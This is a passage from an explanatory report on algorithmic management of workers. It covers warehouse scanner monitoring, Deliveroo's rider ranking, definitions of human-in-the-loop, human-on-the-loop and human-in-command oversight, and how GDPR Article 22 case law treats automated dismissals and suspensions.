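The manager's role is important because the records are often misleading. A worker may appear inactive because a conveyor belt stopped or a scanner logged them out. Training a colleague also looks like inactivity unless someone enters a code for it by hand. When the system flags a worker, a manager can accept their explanation and clear the record, or give a warning. The system had logged one worker's working time as an hour-long break. The worker felt lucky to be on good terms with the managers and thought that others might have had trouble.

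France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, examined similar measures in Amazon's French warehouses and fined the company €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* lists three indicators that it considered illegal. One signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The other two recorded scanner inactivity, one for periods of ten minutes or more and one for shorter gaps. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* adds that supervisors could see each worker's latest error and the number of items they had scanned in the past hour.

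SecurityWeek reported that Amazon said it measured idle time to find supply chain problems quickly. But Amazon agreed to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes and to switch off the signal for fast scanning. A gap in the scans could mean a jammed conveyor or a worker taking a rest, and the scanner data alone do not show which.

Workers also find ways to improve their numbers. One picker printed out barcodes and scanned them in one place, which saved walking to each shelf. Another, who had ten copies of the same book to put away, would scan one copy ten times and then shelve all ten together. So a high rate may partly reflect how well someone understands the system, and a colleague with a lower rate may be working just as hard.

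### Deliveroo's ranking of couriers

The Bologna ruling of 2020 concerned a ranking that the food-delivery company Deliveroo used to decide when its Italian riders could book shifts. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, explains how the ranking worked until the company dropped it in November 2020. The software forecast how many riders the company would need over a week and created a matching number of shifts. Riders with the highest scores could start booking at 11 a.m., while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. and choose from the shifts that were left.

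Two measures determined a rider's score:

- **Reliability** fell if the rider had booked a shift but did not log in during its first 15 minutes.
- **Participation** depended on how often the rider was available at the busiest times, between 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday.

Riders could cancel a shift without losing points if they did so at least 24 hours before it started. If a rider cancelled a Friday evening shift that morning to join a strike, their score would fall and their next booking time might move from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m., without any manager deciding to punish them. By 3 p.m., other riders might have taken the best shifts. If these included the weekend evening shifts, the rider would also have fewer chances to raise their participation score and return to the earlier group.

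Three local trade unions brought the case. Deliveroo argued that riders could cancel a shift up to its start, or log in and make no deliveries. The court found that Deliveroo's contract and website contradicted its claim that late cancellation was harmless. It also rejected the idea that strikers should have to travel to their work area just to log in.

In December 2020, the court ruled that the system was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that an apparently neutral rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law bans discrimination based on people's beliefs, and the court decided that this protection covered trade union activity. It ordered Deliveroo to pay damages to the unions and publish the ruling.

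A witness said that Deliveroo could prevent a rider's score from falling after a technical fault, or after an accident when the rider had consecutive shifts. The company could therefore make exceptions, but it had made none for strikes. The problem in this case was consistency, which supporters of algorithmic management often praise, because a striker lost points in the same way as someone who had not bothered to turn up.

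### How one decision feeds another

The parcel depot's task assignments can put a good worker on the list for possible dismissal. Suppose two workers, Ana and Ben, each take six minutes to do a light task and ten minutes to do a heavy one. The software gives Ana equal numbers of both, but 80 per cent of Ben's tasks are heavy, perhaps because he works near the bay where heavy parcels arrive. Ignoring breaks, Ana completes 60 tasks in an eight-hour shift and Ben completes about 52.

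If the weekly score is based on tasks per hour, Ben's will be 13 per cent lower than Ana's. That may put him among the ten lowest scorers. A careful manager who checked Ben's total would find it accurate.

Checking Ben's assignments as well would be slow, because he has about 260 in a five-day week and the ten flagged workers together have roughly 2,600. Changing how the score is calculated would be easier. If the depot compared Ben's time on each task with the usual time for that type of task, he and Ana would score the same. This would also protect workers not yet flagged. A manager who could only approve or reject dismissals could not make this change.

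Amazon workers told Cheon and Erickson about similar problems. They knew that their assignments affected their rates and had found ways to keep those rates up. One said that pickers who got a route with widely spaced items would log out for about five minutes so that the system gave the route to somebody else, then log back in and hope for a better one. The colleague who got the slow route may not have known why their own rate had fallen. Another worker would pick large quantities of chocolate bars to build up a high rate before dealing with bulky items such as popcorn machines.

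Scores can also affect later assignments. A contractor with a good "kharma" rating got better access to projects, and so more chances to earn good reviews. If the depot gave its highest scorers first choice of tasks, Ana could stay ahead of Ben indefinitely even if she were no faster.

### Effects on working conditions

Managers who use these tools tend to think the tools help. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions. Riso and colleagues report that 65 per cent of European managers said they had more information, 58 per cent said they could decide faster and 39 per cent said they had more autonomy. These are managers' opinions, and the survey did not test whether their decisions were better. Managers in the United States commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

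Some measured evidence suggests that these systems can speed up work. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used an algorithm to decide which messages the volunteers should answer first. Kellogg and colleagues report that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Putting such messages first helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. This mainly benefited the people seeking help, and we can infer little from it about how the volunteers experienced the system.

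The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* summarises its case studies with the International Labour Organization of logistics and healthcare in Italy, France, India and South Africa. It reports simpler processes and gains in efficiency, but warns that jobs could get worse and surveillance could become intrusive.

The evidence on safety is less direct. Uber has used data on braking and acceleration to suggest when drivers might need a rest. Cheon and Erickson cite research in which monitoring made some women gig workers feel safer. Neither example shows that accidents fell. Targets can also create risks. Kumar and Narayanan heard that rigid targets in Indian warehouses took no account of floods or heat, so workers could face penalties for delays they could not prevent.

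Work intensity is one of the most common concerns. EPRS concludes that algorithmic management often makes work more intense, even when managers oversee the system. This is plausible because a manager who reviews warnings may have no power over the pace that leads to them. One Amazon worker said that even 99.6 per cent of the target rate counted as underperformance if the manager did not accept the worker's excuse. Interviews like this show how a target creates pressure but not how many people feel it. Eurofound's survey covers far more people and linked performance monitoring to poorer health and well-being, but it cannot prove that monitoring was the cause.

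Experiments are better at isolating a cause. Riso and colleagues describe one by Margalit and Raviv, who studied 1,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some received positive feedback from an algorithm, while others received identical feedback from a human manager. Those who heard from the algorithm put in less effort, were less thorough and produced lower-quality work. The effect might differ in a permanent job, where people know their manager and may care more about the manager's opinion of them.

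The effects also depend on how employers use the software. In the study of Swedish logistics companies, workers mostly found automated instructions constraining and stressful, although support from the company and a say in how it used the system could help. Workers generally welcomed it when managers' qualitative assessments replaced output figures in performance appraisals.

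## What do human-in-the-loop and human-in-command mean?

People could oversee the parcel depot's software by approving each of its decisions (usually called human-in-the-loop), by watching the results and stepping in when something looks wrong (human-on-the-loop), or by choosing which jobs to give it (human-in-command). The first two terms have fairly settled meanings, but some organisations use "human-in-command" for control over a whole system and others use it for a rule that a person must take the final decision.

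All three are forms of human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight of automated decision-making as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A depot manager who could shut the software down at any time, but never looked at what it was doing, would not meet this definition.

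### The Expert Group's definitions

The three terms appear together in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, published in 2019. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside advisers, wrote the guidelines, which are voluntary. It made human agency and oversight one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and named three ways to provide the oversight:

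- **Human-in-the-loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human-on-the-loop** means that a person can intervene in the system's design and monitors its operation.
- **Human-in-command** means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

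The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in data, reaches a result and acts on it. At the depot, one such cycle runs whenever a worker finishes a task. The software checks which parcels are waiting and who is free, picks the worker's next task and sends it to their scanner. The Expert Group was writing about AI, but its terms apply equally well to a system that follows a fixed formula.

Its definition of human-in-the-loop requires only that a person be able to intervene. Others use the term more strictly. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a guide for organisations that use AI, applies it to cases where a person may need to approve each decision before it takes effect.

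The Expert Group's definition therefore covers a system that acts unless a person objects, because the manager could have cancelled each dismissal, even if nobody did. The stricter version requires the manager to approve each dismissal before it takes effect, so it excludes such a system.

Someone "on the loop" oversees the system as a whole. An analyst at the depot might set the rules for sharing out heavy parcels and then watch a screen that shows where queues are forming. The analyst would not see most assignments, but could change the rules if they worked badly.

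Being in command also means deciding whether to use the system for a given purpose at all. The analyst can adjust how the software ranks workers for dismissal, but someone in command could decide that the depot should not use it for this, or should stop doing so during the Christmas rush, when the figures are unreliable. According to the Expert Group, command can include not using a system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion people have when they use it, and making sure that someone can override its decisions.

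The Expert Group warned that human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person can intervene in every decision cycle, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It added that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### What people could check at the depot

Checking the depot's 12,000 daily task assignments at 30 seconds each would take 100 hours, or more than twelve eight-hour shifts. The next table compares this with the software's other decisions, assuming a five-day week. The times for each check are illustrative.

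| Decision | Number per week | Time per check | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | 60,000 | 30 seconds | 500 hours |
| Weekly performance score | 200 | 5 minutes | About 17 hours |
| Flag for possible dismissal | 10 | 1 hour | 10 hours |

The depot could hire twelve people to check assignments, but this would be a poor use of their time and would slow everyone else down. Each worker gets about 60 tasks in a shift. If they had to wait 30 seconds for someone to approve each one, every worker would lose about half an hour a day, a total of 100 hours across the depot.

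These figures are a stronger objection to the strict version of human-in-the-loop than to the Expert Group's version. The depot could put a button on each scanner that let workers query an assignment before starting it. If they queried one assignment in every hundred, a supervisor would get 120 queries a day, which would take an hour at 30 seconds each. A person could then intervene in any assignment without looking at all of them. This would work only if workers felt free to press the button and did not lose points for the time it took.

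A reviewer who checks every assignment could also miss the most harmful errors, such as Ben's unequal share of heavy parcels. Each assignment looks sensible by itself if Ben is the nearest free worker, so the reviewer could approve a week of them without noticing the problem. A list showing what share of each worker's tasks were heavy would make it obvious. Reading that list for 200 workers, at ten seconds a line, would take a little over half an hour.

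Someone on the loop is therefore better placed than someone in the loop to notice unfair patterns, but worse placed to notice a mistake about one person. Suppose a worker's faulty scanner failed to record half of what she did over two days. In a table of 200 workers, she would seem to have had a slow week. A manager who spent an hour on her case and asked her about it would probably find out what had happened.

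Saying that a system has "a human in the loop" is of little use without saying which decision the human can affect. The depot could truthfully say this because a manager checks the ten flags, even if nobody looks at the assignments and scores behind them.

### Where "human-in-command" came from

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU's institutions, and its members represent employers, workers and other groups in society. In May 2017 it adopted an opinion calling for a "human-in-command approach" to AI. Catelijne Muller, the Workers' Group member responsible for drafting the opinion, said in the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, that humans should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". She said this included deciding which tasks to hand over to AI and how transparent it should be.

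Muller was talking about society as much as about individual organisations. She said it was "up to us" to decide whether AI should do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions. The Committee added that these questions could not be left to business alone, and that governments, scientists and the social partners (employers' and workers' organisations) should also be involved. In this sense, people exercise command mainly by making choices about a type of system, often before it has made a decision about anyone.

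The idea was not controversial at the time. The EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish text of the opinion, records 159 votes in favour, 3 against and 14 abstentions. It probably helped that the principle was broad enough for employers and trade unions to support it without agreeing on which humans should be in command.

Muller's more specific idea, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, was that the level of risk would determine who made a decision. If the risk was high, people would decide, possibly with a machine's help. Otherwise a machine could decide, as long as a human could explain its reasons, and this required a human "in command".

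Under Muller's approach, a manager at the depot might decide on dismissals while the software assigned tasks. Someone would still have to be able to explain why Ben kept getting heavy parcels. That would be easy if the software always chose the nearest free worker. If it used a learned model that nobody at the depot understood, nobody would be in command of it in Muller's sense, even if several people were allowed to switch it off.

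In January 2019, *Work for a brighter future* gave "human-in-command" a different meaning. It recommended a human-in-command approach to ensure that "the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings". The report came from the Global Commission on the Future of Work, an independent body set up by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, ahead of the ILO's centenary.

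The ILO's commission wanted a human in command so that machines would not take final decisions about work. This is close to the reverse of Muller's more specific idea, which was that a human in command would allow a machine to take some decisions safely. If the depot's directors had carefully tested and approved a system that dismissed people automatically, they could say that they controlled how the depot used AI, but not that a human had taken the final decision to dismiss anyone.

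The recommendation does not specify which decisions "affect work". A literal reading would include all 12,000 daily assignments, since each one determines what somebody does next, and would therefore require the 100 hours of checking a day that makes human-in-the-loop impractical. The word "final" may have been meant to limit the recommendation to more serious decisions such as dismissals, but a company could reasonably ask whether a cancelled shift counts.

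Cyril Ramaphosa, the President of South Africa and one of the commission's two chairs, explained the phrase in yet another way. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported him as saying that the approach would ensure that technology frees workers and improves work "rather than reducing their control". He was describing workers' control over their own jobs. A depot where a scanner controls workers' every movement but a manager signs each dismissal would satisfy the wording of the recommendation, but it would be hard to argue that it satisfied Ramaphosa's explanation.

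The Expert Group's guidelines came out about three months later, and their definition is closer to the Committee's. When the Commission announced its plan for an expert group in March 2018, the Committee welcomed it as a response to requests in the Committee's 2017 opinion, according to EU Reporter. In a January 2019 position paper, the Committee repeated its call for human-in-command and asked for the group's guidelines to include transparency principles for AI that employers use to hire workers or to assess or control their performance.

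The Committee wanted human-in-command to be guaranteed, but the Expert Group listed it alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as a way of achieving oversight. A company could therefore follow the Expert Group's guidelines by relying on one of the others.

### "Human in control"

In June 2020, the European Social Partners (2020) signed a framework agreement on digitalisation that uses another phrase. One of its four main sections is about AI and "guaranteeing the human in control principle". BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP signed for employers, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed for workers.

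The agreement calls for a guarantee of human control over machines and AI in the workplace but doesn't define the principle. It leaves open whether the humans are managers or workers, which decisions they control and what they can do if they disagree with the system. The same section lists "effective oversight" separately, which suggests that the signatories saw control as more than oversight.

Under a later section, workers affected by an employer's use of AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal can request human intervention or contest the decision. This right would be less necessary if the principle already required a person to make every such decision. The signatories probably accepted that some decisions would be automated at first, and that a person would get involved afterwards if a worker asked.

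The agreement also lets member organisations put questions about its content to the signatories, who may reply "jointly or separately". An employers' association and a trade union could therefore ask what "human in control" means and receive two different official answers. Leaving the term undefined may have made the agreement easier to sign, but it gave employers little guidance about what to change.

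The European Parliament took up the phrase in its December 2025 resolution and linked the "human-in-control-principle" to a clear assignment of responsibility for overseeing each system, so that workers know whom to contact to exercise their rights. The person responsible must have the competence, training and authority to do the job. Parliament also warned against oversight that is only a formality, and said that effective oversight requires a real ability to understand the system, monitor it and intervene. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reports that 451 members voted for the recommendations, 45 voted against and 153 abstained.

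Parliament wants continuous human oversight of all decisions that algorithmic management systems take or support. At the depot, this could mean that someone monitors the 12,000 daily assignments as a whole and has the power to overrule any of them, since requiring people to check each one would not be sensible. Parliament would add a separate rule that a human must always take certain decisions, including dismissals. This rule resembles the ILO commission's idea, but Parliament did not make it part of the definition of human control.

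There is little reason to treat "command" and "control" as distinct concepts. Muller described human-in-command as an approach in which "people retain control over these machines at all times". Policies are better compared by the powers they give people than by which of the two words they use.

### The concepts compared

The table sets out each concept as the organisation that used it described it. "Not specified" means that the definition leaves the point open.

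| Concept and source | What people control | When | Who | Power | What can still happen without a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop, Expert Group | Each decision | In every decision cycle | Not specified | To intervene | A decision can take effect if nobody steps in |
| Human-in-the-loop, AI Forum New Zealand | Each decision | Before it takes effect | A person who must approve it | To approve or refuse | The software can score, rank and recommend |
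| Human-on-the-loop, Expert Group | The system's design and operation | During design and use | Not specified | To change the design and step in | Individual decisions can take effect unseen |
| Human-in-command, EESC | If, when and how people use AI | Before and during use | Society, including governments and social partners | To refuse, limit or shape its use | Individual decisions, within those limits |
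| Human-in-command, Expert Group | The system's overall activity and its use in particular situations | Before and during use | Not specified | Can include non-use, setting discretion and ensuring override | Individual decisions, if those in command allow it |
| Human-in-command, Global Commission on the Future of Work | Final decisions affecting work | When the decision is made | "Human beings" | To take the decision | Monitoring, scoring and recommending |
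| Human in control, European Social Partners | Machines and AI at work | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Unclear |
| Human in control, European Parliament | All decisions that the systems take or support | Continuously, and on review | Designated people with competence, training and authority | To override | Routine decisions, but not dismissals and others on a reserved list |

The column on who holds the power is the vaguest. In an ordinary workplace, the employer buys the software and decides who may change its settings, so an unspecified "human" will usually be a manager or someone a manager has chosen. Workers told that humans are in command may reasonably ask whether any of those humans would listen to them.

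### Why neither one guarantees the other

Suppose the depot belongs to a large company whose head office chose the scoring software. The local manager must approve every dismissal and spends an hour on each flagged worker. When Ben is flagged one week, the manager talks to him, finds out about the heavy parcels and refuses to dismiss him.

Ben's job is safe for now. The manager is in the loop for dismissals but not in command of the system, because the manager cannot change the scoring rule, how the software shares out parcels or how many people it flags. Ben may well be on the list again the following week. The software will produce 520 flags a year for a workforce of 200, and the manager will have to judge each one correctly.

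Someone else may have that command. Head office could change the rule, or tell the supplier to change it, if anyone there knew about the problem. Or the supplier may control the rule and be unwilling to change it for one customer. The company could then still stop using the software, but that would be expensive if every rota and assignment depended on it.

The directors of a depot could have full control of their system and still let it dismiss the ten lowest scorers each week without showing anyone the names. They might have written the scoring formula themselves, tested it and explained it to the workers. They might also meet every three months to examine its effects, and be able to change it or switch it off whenever they like.

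These directors decide if, when and how the depot uses its software, which matches Muller's description of being in command. They can probably meet the Expert Group's definition too. But by their first quarterly meeting, the software would have dismissed 130 people without anyone considering a single case, so under the ILO commission's definition nobody would have been in command.

The Expert Group says only that human-in-command "can" include the power to override a system's decisions, and the directors could keep that power without ever using it. A supporter of human-in-command might fairly object that letting software dismiss people unseen goes against the spirit of the idea. The EDPS's definition of human oversight is more useful here because it requires someone to actively monitor the system and evaluate its decisions, which checking the totals every three months is unlikely to satisfy.

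People in command can put a reviewer in the loop, as the directors could by requiring a manager's signature, but a reviewer has no similar way to gain command. This makes human-in-command the stronger power for preventing unfair treatment across a whole workforce. However, it does not protect a worker whom the software has just dismissed if the directors never used that power.

### How both sides use the phrase

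The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) had introduced "human-in-command" almost unanimously, but by January 2025 its members were divided over what should follow from it. They were debating an opinion on "pro-worker AI" by Franca Salis-Madinier, which called for rules to fill gaps in workers' protection and, in the EESC's summary, "ensure that humans remain in control in all human-machine interactions".

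Members of the Employers' Group proposed replacing the whole text. In *Pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Ardhe, Blijlevens and colleagues (2025) agreed that the development and use of AI "must always follow the human in command principle", but argued that EU law already followed it. They counted 116 pieces of legislation in the EU's digital agenda and said that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing employment laws were enough to deal with AI at work. In their view, the EU should enforce these laws before adding to them, because more rules would raise companies' costs and discourage investment. In BIA's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, Stefano Mallia, the group's president, also called for full enforcement of the existing framework so that companies follow the principle.

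The employers' text failed by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, but the EESC's *Pro-worker AI* notes that it won enough support for the Committee to attach it to the final opinion. The opinion passed by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions, according to the EESC. The 2017 opinion had passed by 159 votes to 3, but it was about AI in society generally, while the 2025 debate was about whether companies needed new legal duties. The closer vote therefore doesn't show that employers had turned against human-in-command.

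Ardhe and colleagues also reported that the social partners' 2020 agreement requires AI systems to follow the "human in command principle", but the agreement says "human in control". This may have been a slip, as they gave the correct phrase earlier in the same paragraph. Still, it suggests that they saw the two as interchangeable.

Trade unions have used the principle to ask for the opposite outcome. *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, a resolution the ETUC adopted in March 2025, called for workers and their representatives to have the right "to challenge and overturn AI decisions" that affect their jobs or well-being. It also called for employers to be required to involve trade unions in decisions about AI at work. The ETUC argued that whether AI is good or bad for workers depends on how employers use it and who controls it. According to a later statement published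 by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, the ETUC has asked for the human-in-command principle to be written into the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act.

The ETUC's version gives affected workers the right to overturn decisions, which neither the Expert Group's nor the ILO commission's did. If Ben could reverse his own dismissal, he would have more authority over it than his manager. The ETUC presumably means that workers should be able to get a wrong decision reversed through some fair procedure, but it would matter a great deal who made the final decision in that procedure.

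Whether the employers were right about existing law depends on which meaning of human-in-command one has in mind:

- **Control over if, when and how to use AI.** Employers already have a good deal of this, within the limits of the law. If the power should belong to society or to workers as well, existing law gives them a much smaller share, mainly through rights to information and consultation.
- **Oversight of a system, with the power to override it.** The AI Act supports the employers' case for high-risk AI systems, since the people who oversee them must be able to disregard or reverse the output. It would not help workers whose scores came from a fixed formula, which the Act does not cover.
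- **Final decisions by human beings.** The employers described the GDPR as banning fully automated decisions in employment. This overstates the protection, because the ban has exceptions.

The employers' list of existing protections also includes the Platform Work Directive, which requires human oversight and review but would not cover an ordinary depot. The employers opposed extending its rules to other companies, arguing that they were designed for platforms and would hinder new technology elsewhere. That is a serious objection to extending the rules, but it doesn't show that the law already keeps humans in command outside platforms.

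The Quality Jobs Act could settle some of this. The Commission held its second consultation with employers and trade unions on the Act from July to 28 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* lists algorithmic management among the five areas under discussion. The proposals focused on transparency in automated decision-making and limits on excessive monitoring.

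An Act that only required a human to be "in command" would not settle the disagreement. The directors who let software dismiss ten people a week could claim to comply, because they control the system. The manager who signs every dismissal could also claim to comply, even though nobody at the depot can change the scoring rule behind those dismissals.

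## When is a decision at work fully automated in law?

Under EU data protection law, a decision is fully automated if no person had a real part in that particular decision, even if the employer describes its staff as "in the loop" or "in command". Article 22 of the GDPR forbids such decisions when they have serious consequences, unless one of three exceptions applies. It does not cover decisions in which a person had a real part, even if software strongly influenced the result.

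### The three conditions in Article 22

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal website, breaks the article down into three conditions. There must be a decision about an individual, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person.

A dismissal clearly meets the last condition, because it ends a contract. In guidelines from 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national privacy regulators that later became the European Data Protection Board, also included decisions that deny someone a job. For less drastic decisions, the group looked at how much they change a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether they lead to exclusion or discrimination. Sending Ben to fetch one heavy parcel would hardly qualify, but giving him mostly heavy parcels for a year might if it put his job at risk.

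Article 22 gives people a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, which left it unclear whether they had to object first. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An employer therefore can't defend an automatic dismissal by pointing out that the worker never asked for a human to decide.

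### Exceptions and safeguards

The law firm TLT lists the exceptions in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. An organisation may make a fully automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- the person has given explicit consent
- EU or national law authorises it

An employer would struggle to use any of these for dismissals. The regulators interpret "necessary" strictly, so being cheaper is not enough to justify automation. Their guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. But the parcel depot flags only ten people a week, and a manager could investigate them all in ten hours.

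Consent must be freely given, and regulators doubt that most workers can freely refuse their employer. If a worker signs for fear of losing their job, the signature is weak evidence of free consent. The exception for decisions authorised by law varies by country, and the authorising law must include suitable safeguards.

When an employer relies on a contract or consent, it must give the worker at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Further restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership. If the depot's score fell whenever a worker was off sick, it would probably be using health data, and the contract exception alone would not be enough.

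These safeguards mostly help after the decision. A worker dismissed by software on Friday could demand a human review on Monday, but would be out of work in the meantime.

### When human involvement is only a token

Article 22 applies only if a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. Lawyers have long worried about this restriction, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, because a literal reading would let an employer avoid the article by having someone click "approve".

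The 2018 guidelines require human oversight to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing them, the regulators still regard the decision as fully automated.

A person can have competence without authority, or the reverse. Suppose the depot's shift supervisor knows that Ben works beside the bay where heavy parcels arrive, and so could spot the mistake, but is not allowed to take anyone off the list. A personnel officer in another city might be able to cancel any dismissal but see only names and scores, which give no reason to cancel Ben's. Neither would satisfy the guidelines, and having both sign the form probably would not help.

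### The Uber and Ola rulings

The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023. Four Uber drivers had lost access to their accounts after the company's software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said people had made the final decisions. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the original case, two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated a driver.

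In 2021, the lower court accepted that the decisions were not fully automated. The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention, as the German news site Netzpolitik explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

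The AI Incident Database, which reproduces an account sympathetic to the drivers, adds that the reviewers worked in an office in Kraków and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court concluded that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of Uber's four messages to the drivers gave no specific details of the alleged breach, while the fourth described the behaviour involved.

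Uber had to show that its reviewers had examined each file carefully, and it failed to do so, though the ruling does not prove that they were careless. The ruling also suggests that adding more reviewers is not much use if none of them speaks to the worker or can explain the decision.

The drivers mainly won access to information. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests in all three of the Uber and Ola cases it decided that day. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court did not let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold what drivers needed to understand the decisions. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

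The case against Ola concerned less drastic decisions than dismissal. The drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. In 2021, a lower court had ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. Between them, the appeal rulings also treated ride allocation, pricing and driver ratings as automated decisions under Article 22.

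It is harder to say what this means for the depot's 12,000 daily task assignments. A driver's earnings depend on their rides, but depot workers get the same hourly wage whichever parcel they fetch. Ben would have to argue that the assignments affected him significantly through his score.

A pending Dutch case may clarify how far Article 22 covers routine decisions of this kind. Stichting WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers in seven countries, argues in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber breaks the article every time its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride. The consultancy Oxera, which the foundation commissioned to estimate the losses, estimated that 48 per cent of drivers in its Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary and were produced for one side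 of the case, and they imply that about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose out.

### The 2026 fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the authority found that no human was involved in two types of decision. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

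Uber plans to appeal. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

If the decision stands, it will matter to employers who think reviewing a case later is enough. The authority treated a temporary suspension as a decision in its own right, because a suspended driver cannot earn anything. Suppose the depot's software blocked Ben's badge and stopped his pay until a manager could hear his case. The suspension might breach Article 22 even if the manager then investigated thoroughly.

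### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about her, because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting her application.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's description of usual practice. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even if bank employees were involved, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out.

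The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If it had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, the bank could have said that an employee was responsible for the decision, so Article 22 did not apply. SCHUFA could have said that it had only supplied a number. OQ would then have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank might not have been able to give her one.

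The same could happen at work if the depot bought its performance scores from an outside supplier and dismissed nearly everyone who scored badly. The supplier's position would be much like SCHUFA's. If the depot calculated the scores itself, the argument would be weaker, because the same company would control both the formula and the dismissals. A court could still ask how strongly the manager relied on the score, but the SCHUFA ruling does not directly settle that case.

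The Court also didn't say what percentage amounts to "almost all". If the depot's manager dismissed 500 of the 520 people flagged in a year, or 96 per cent, the score would seem to determine who is dismissed. If the manager dismissed 300, or 58 per cent, that would be much harder to argue. A high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, since a careful manager might agree with an accurate system. But it would be suspicious at this depot, because the software flags the lowest 5 per cent every week, however well they work.

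### What the employer must explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case where a phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The person can require the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that giving them only a complex formula or algorithm is not enough. Most people could not work out from it why they had been refused.

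The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. The depot could tell Ben, "You completed about 52 tasks a day, and 80 per cent of them were heavy. If half had been heavy, you would have completed 60 and would not have been on the list." This would be more useful to him than the source code and would show him what to challenge.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they cannot simply refuse to answer. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes a procedure in which a court or regulator examines the disputed information in private, then decides how much the person may see.

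The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for fully automated decisions. If a manager had a meaningful part in dismissing Ben, he could still ask for a copy of his personal data, but the depot might not have to explain how the score worked.

### The British and Californian tests

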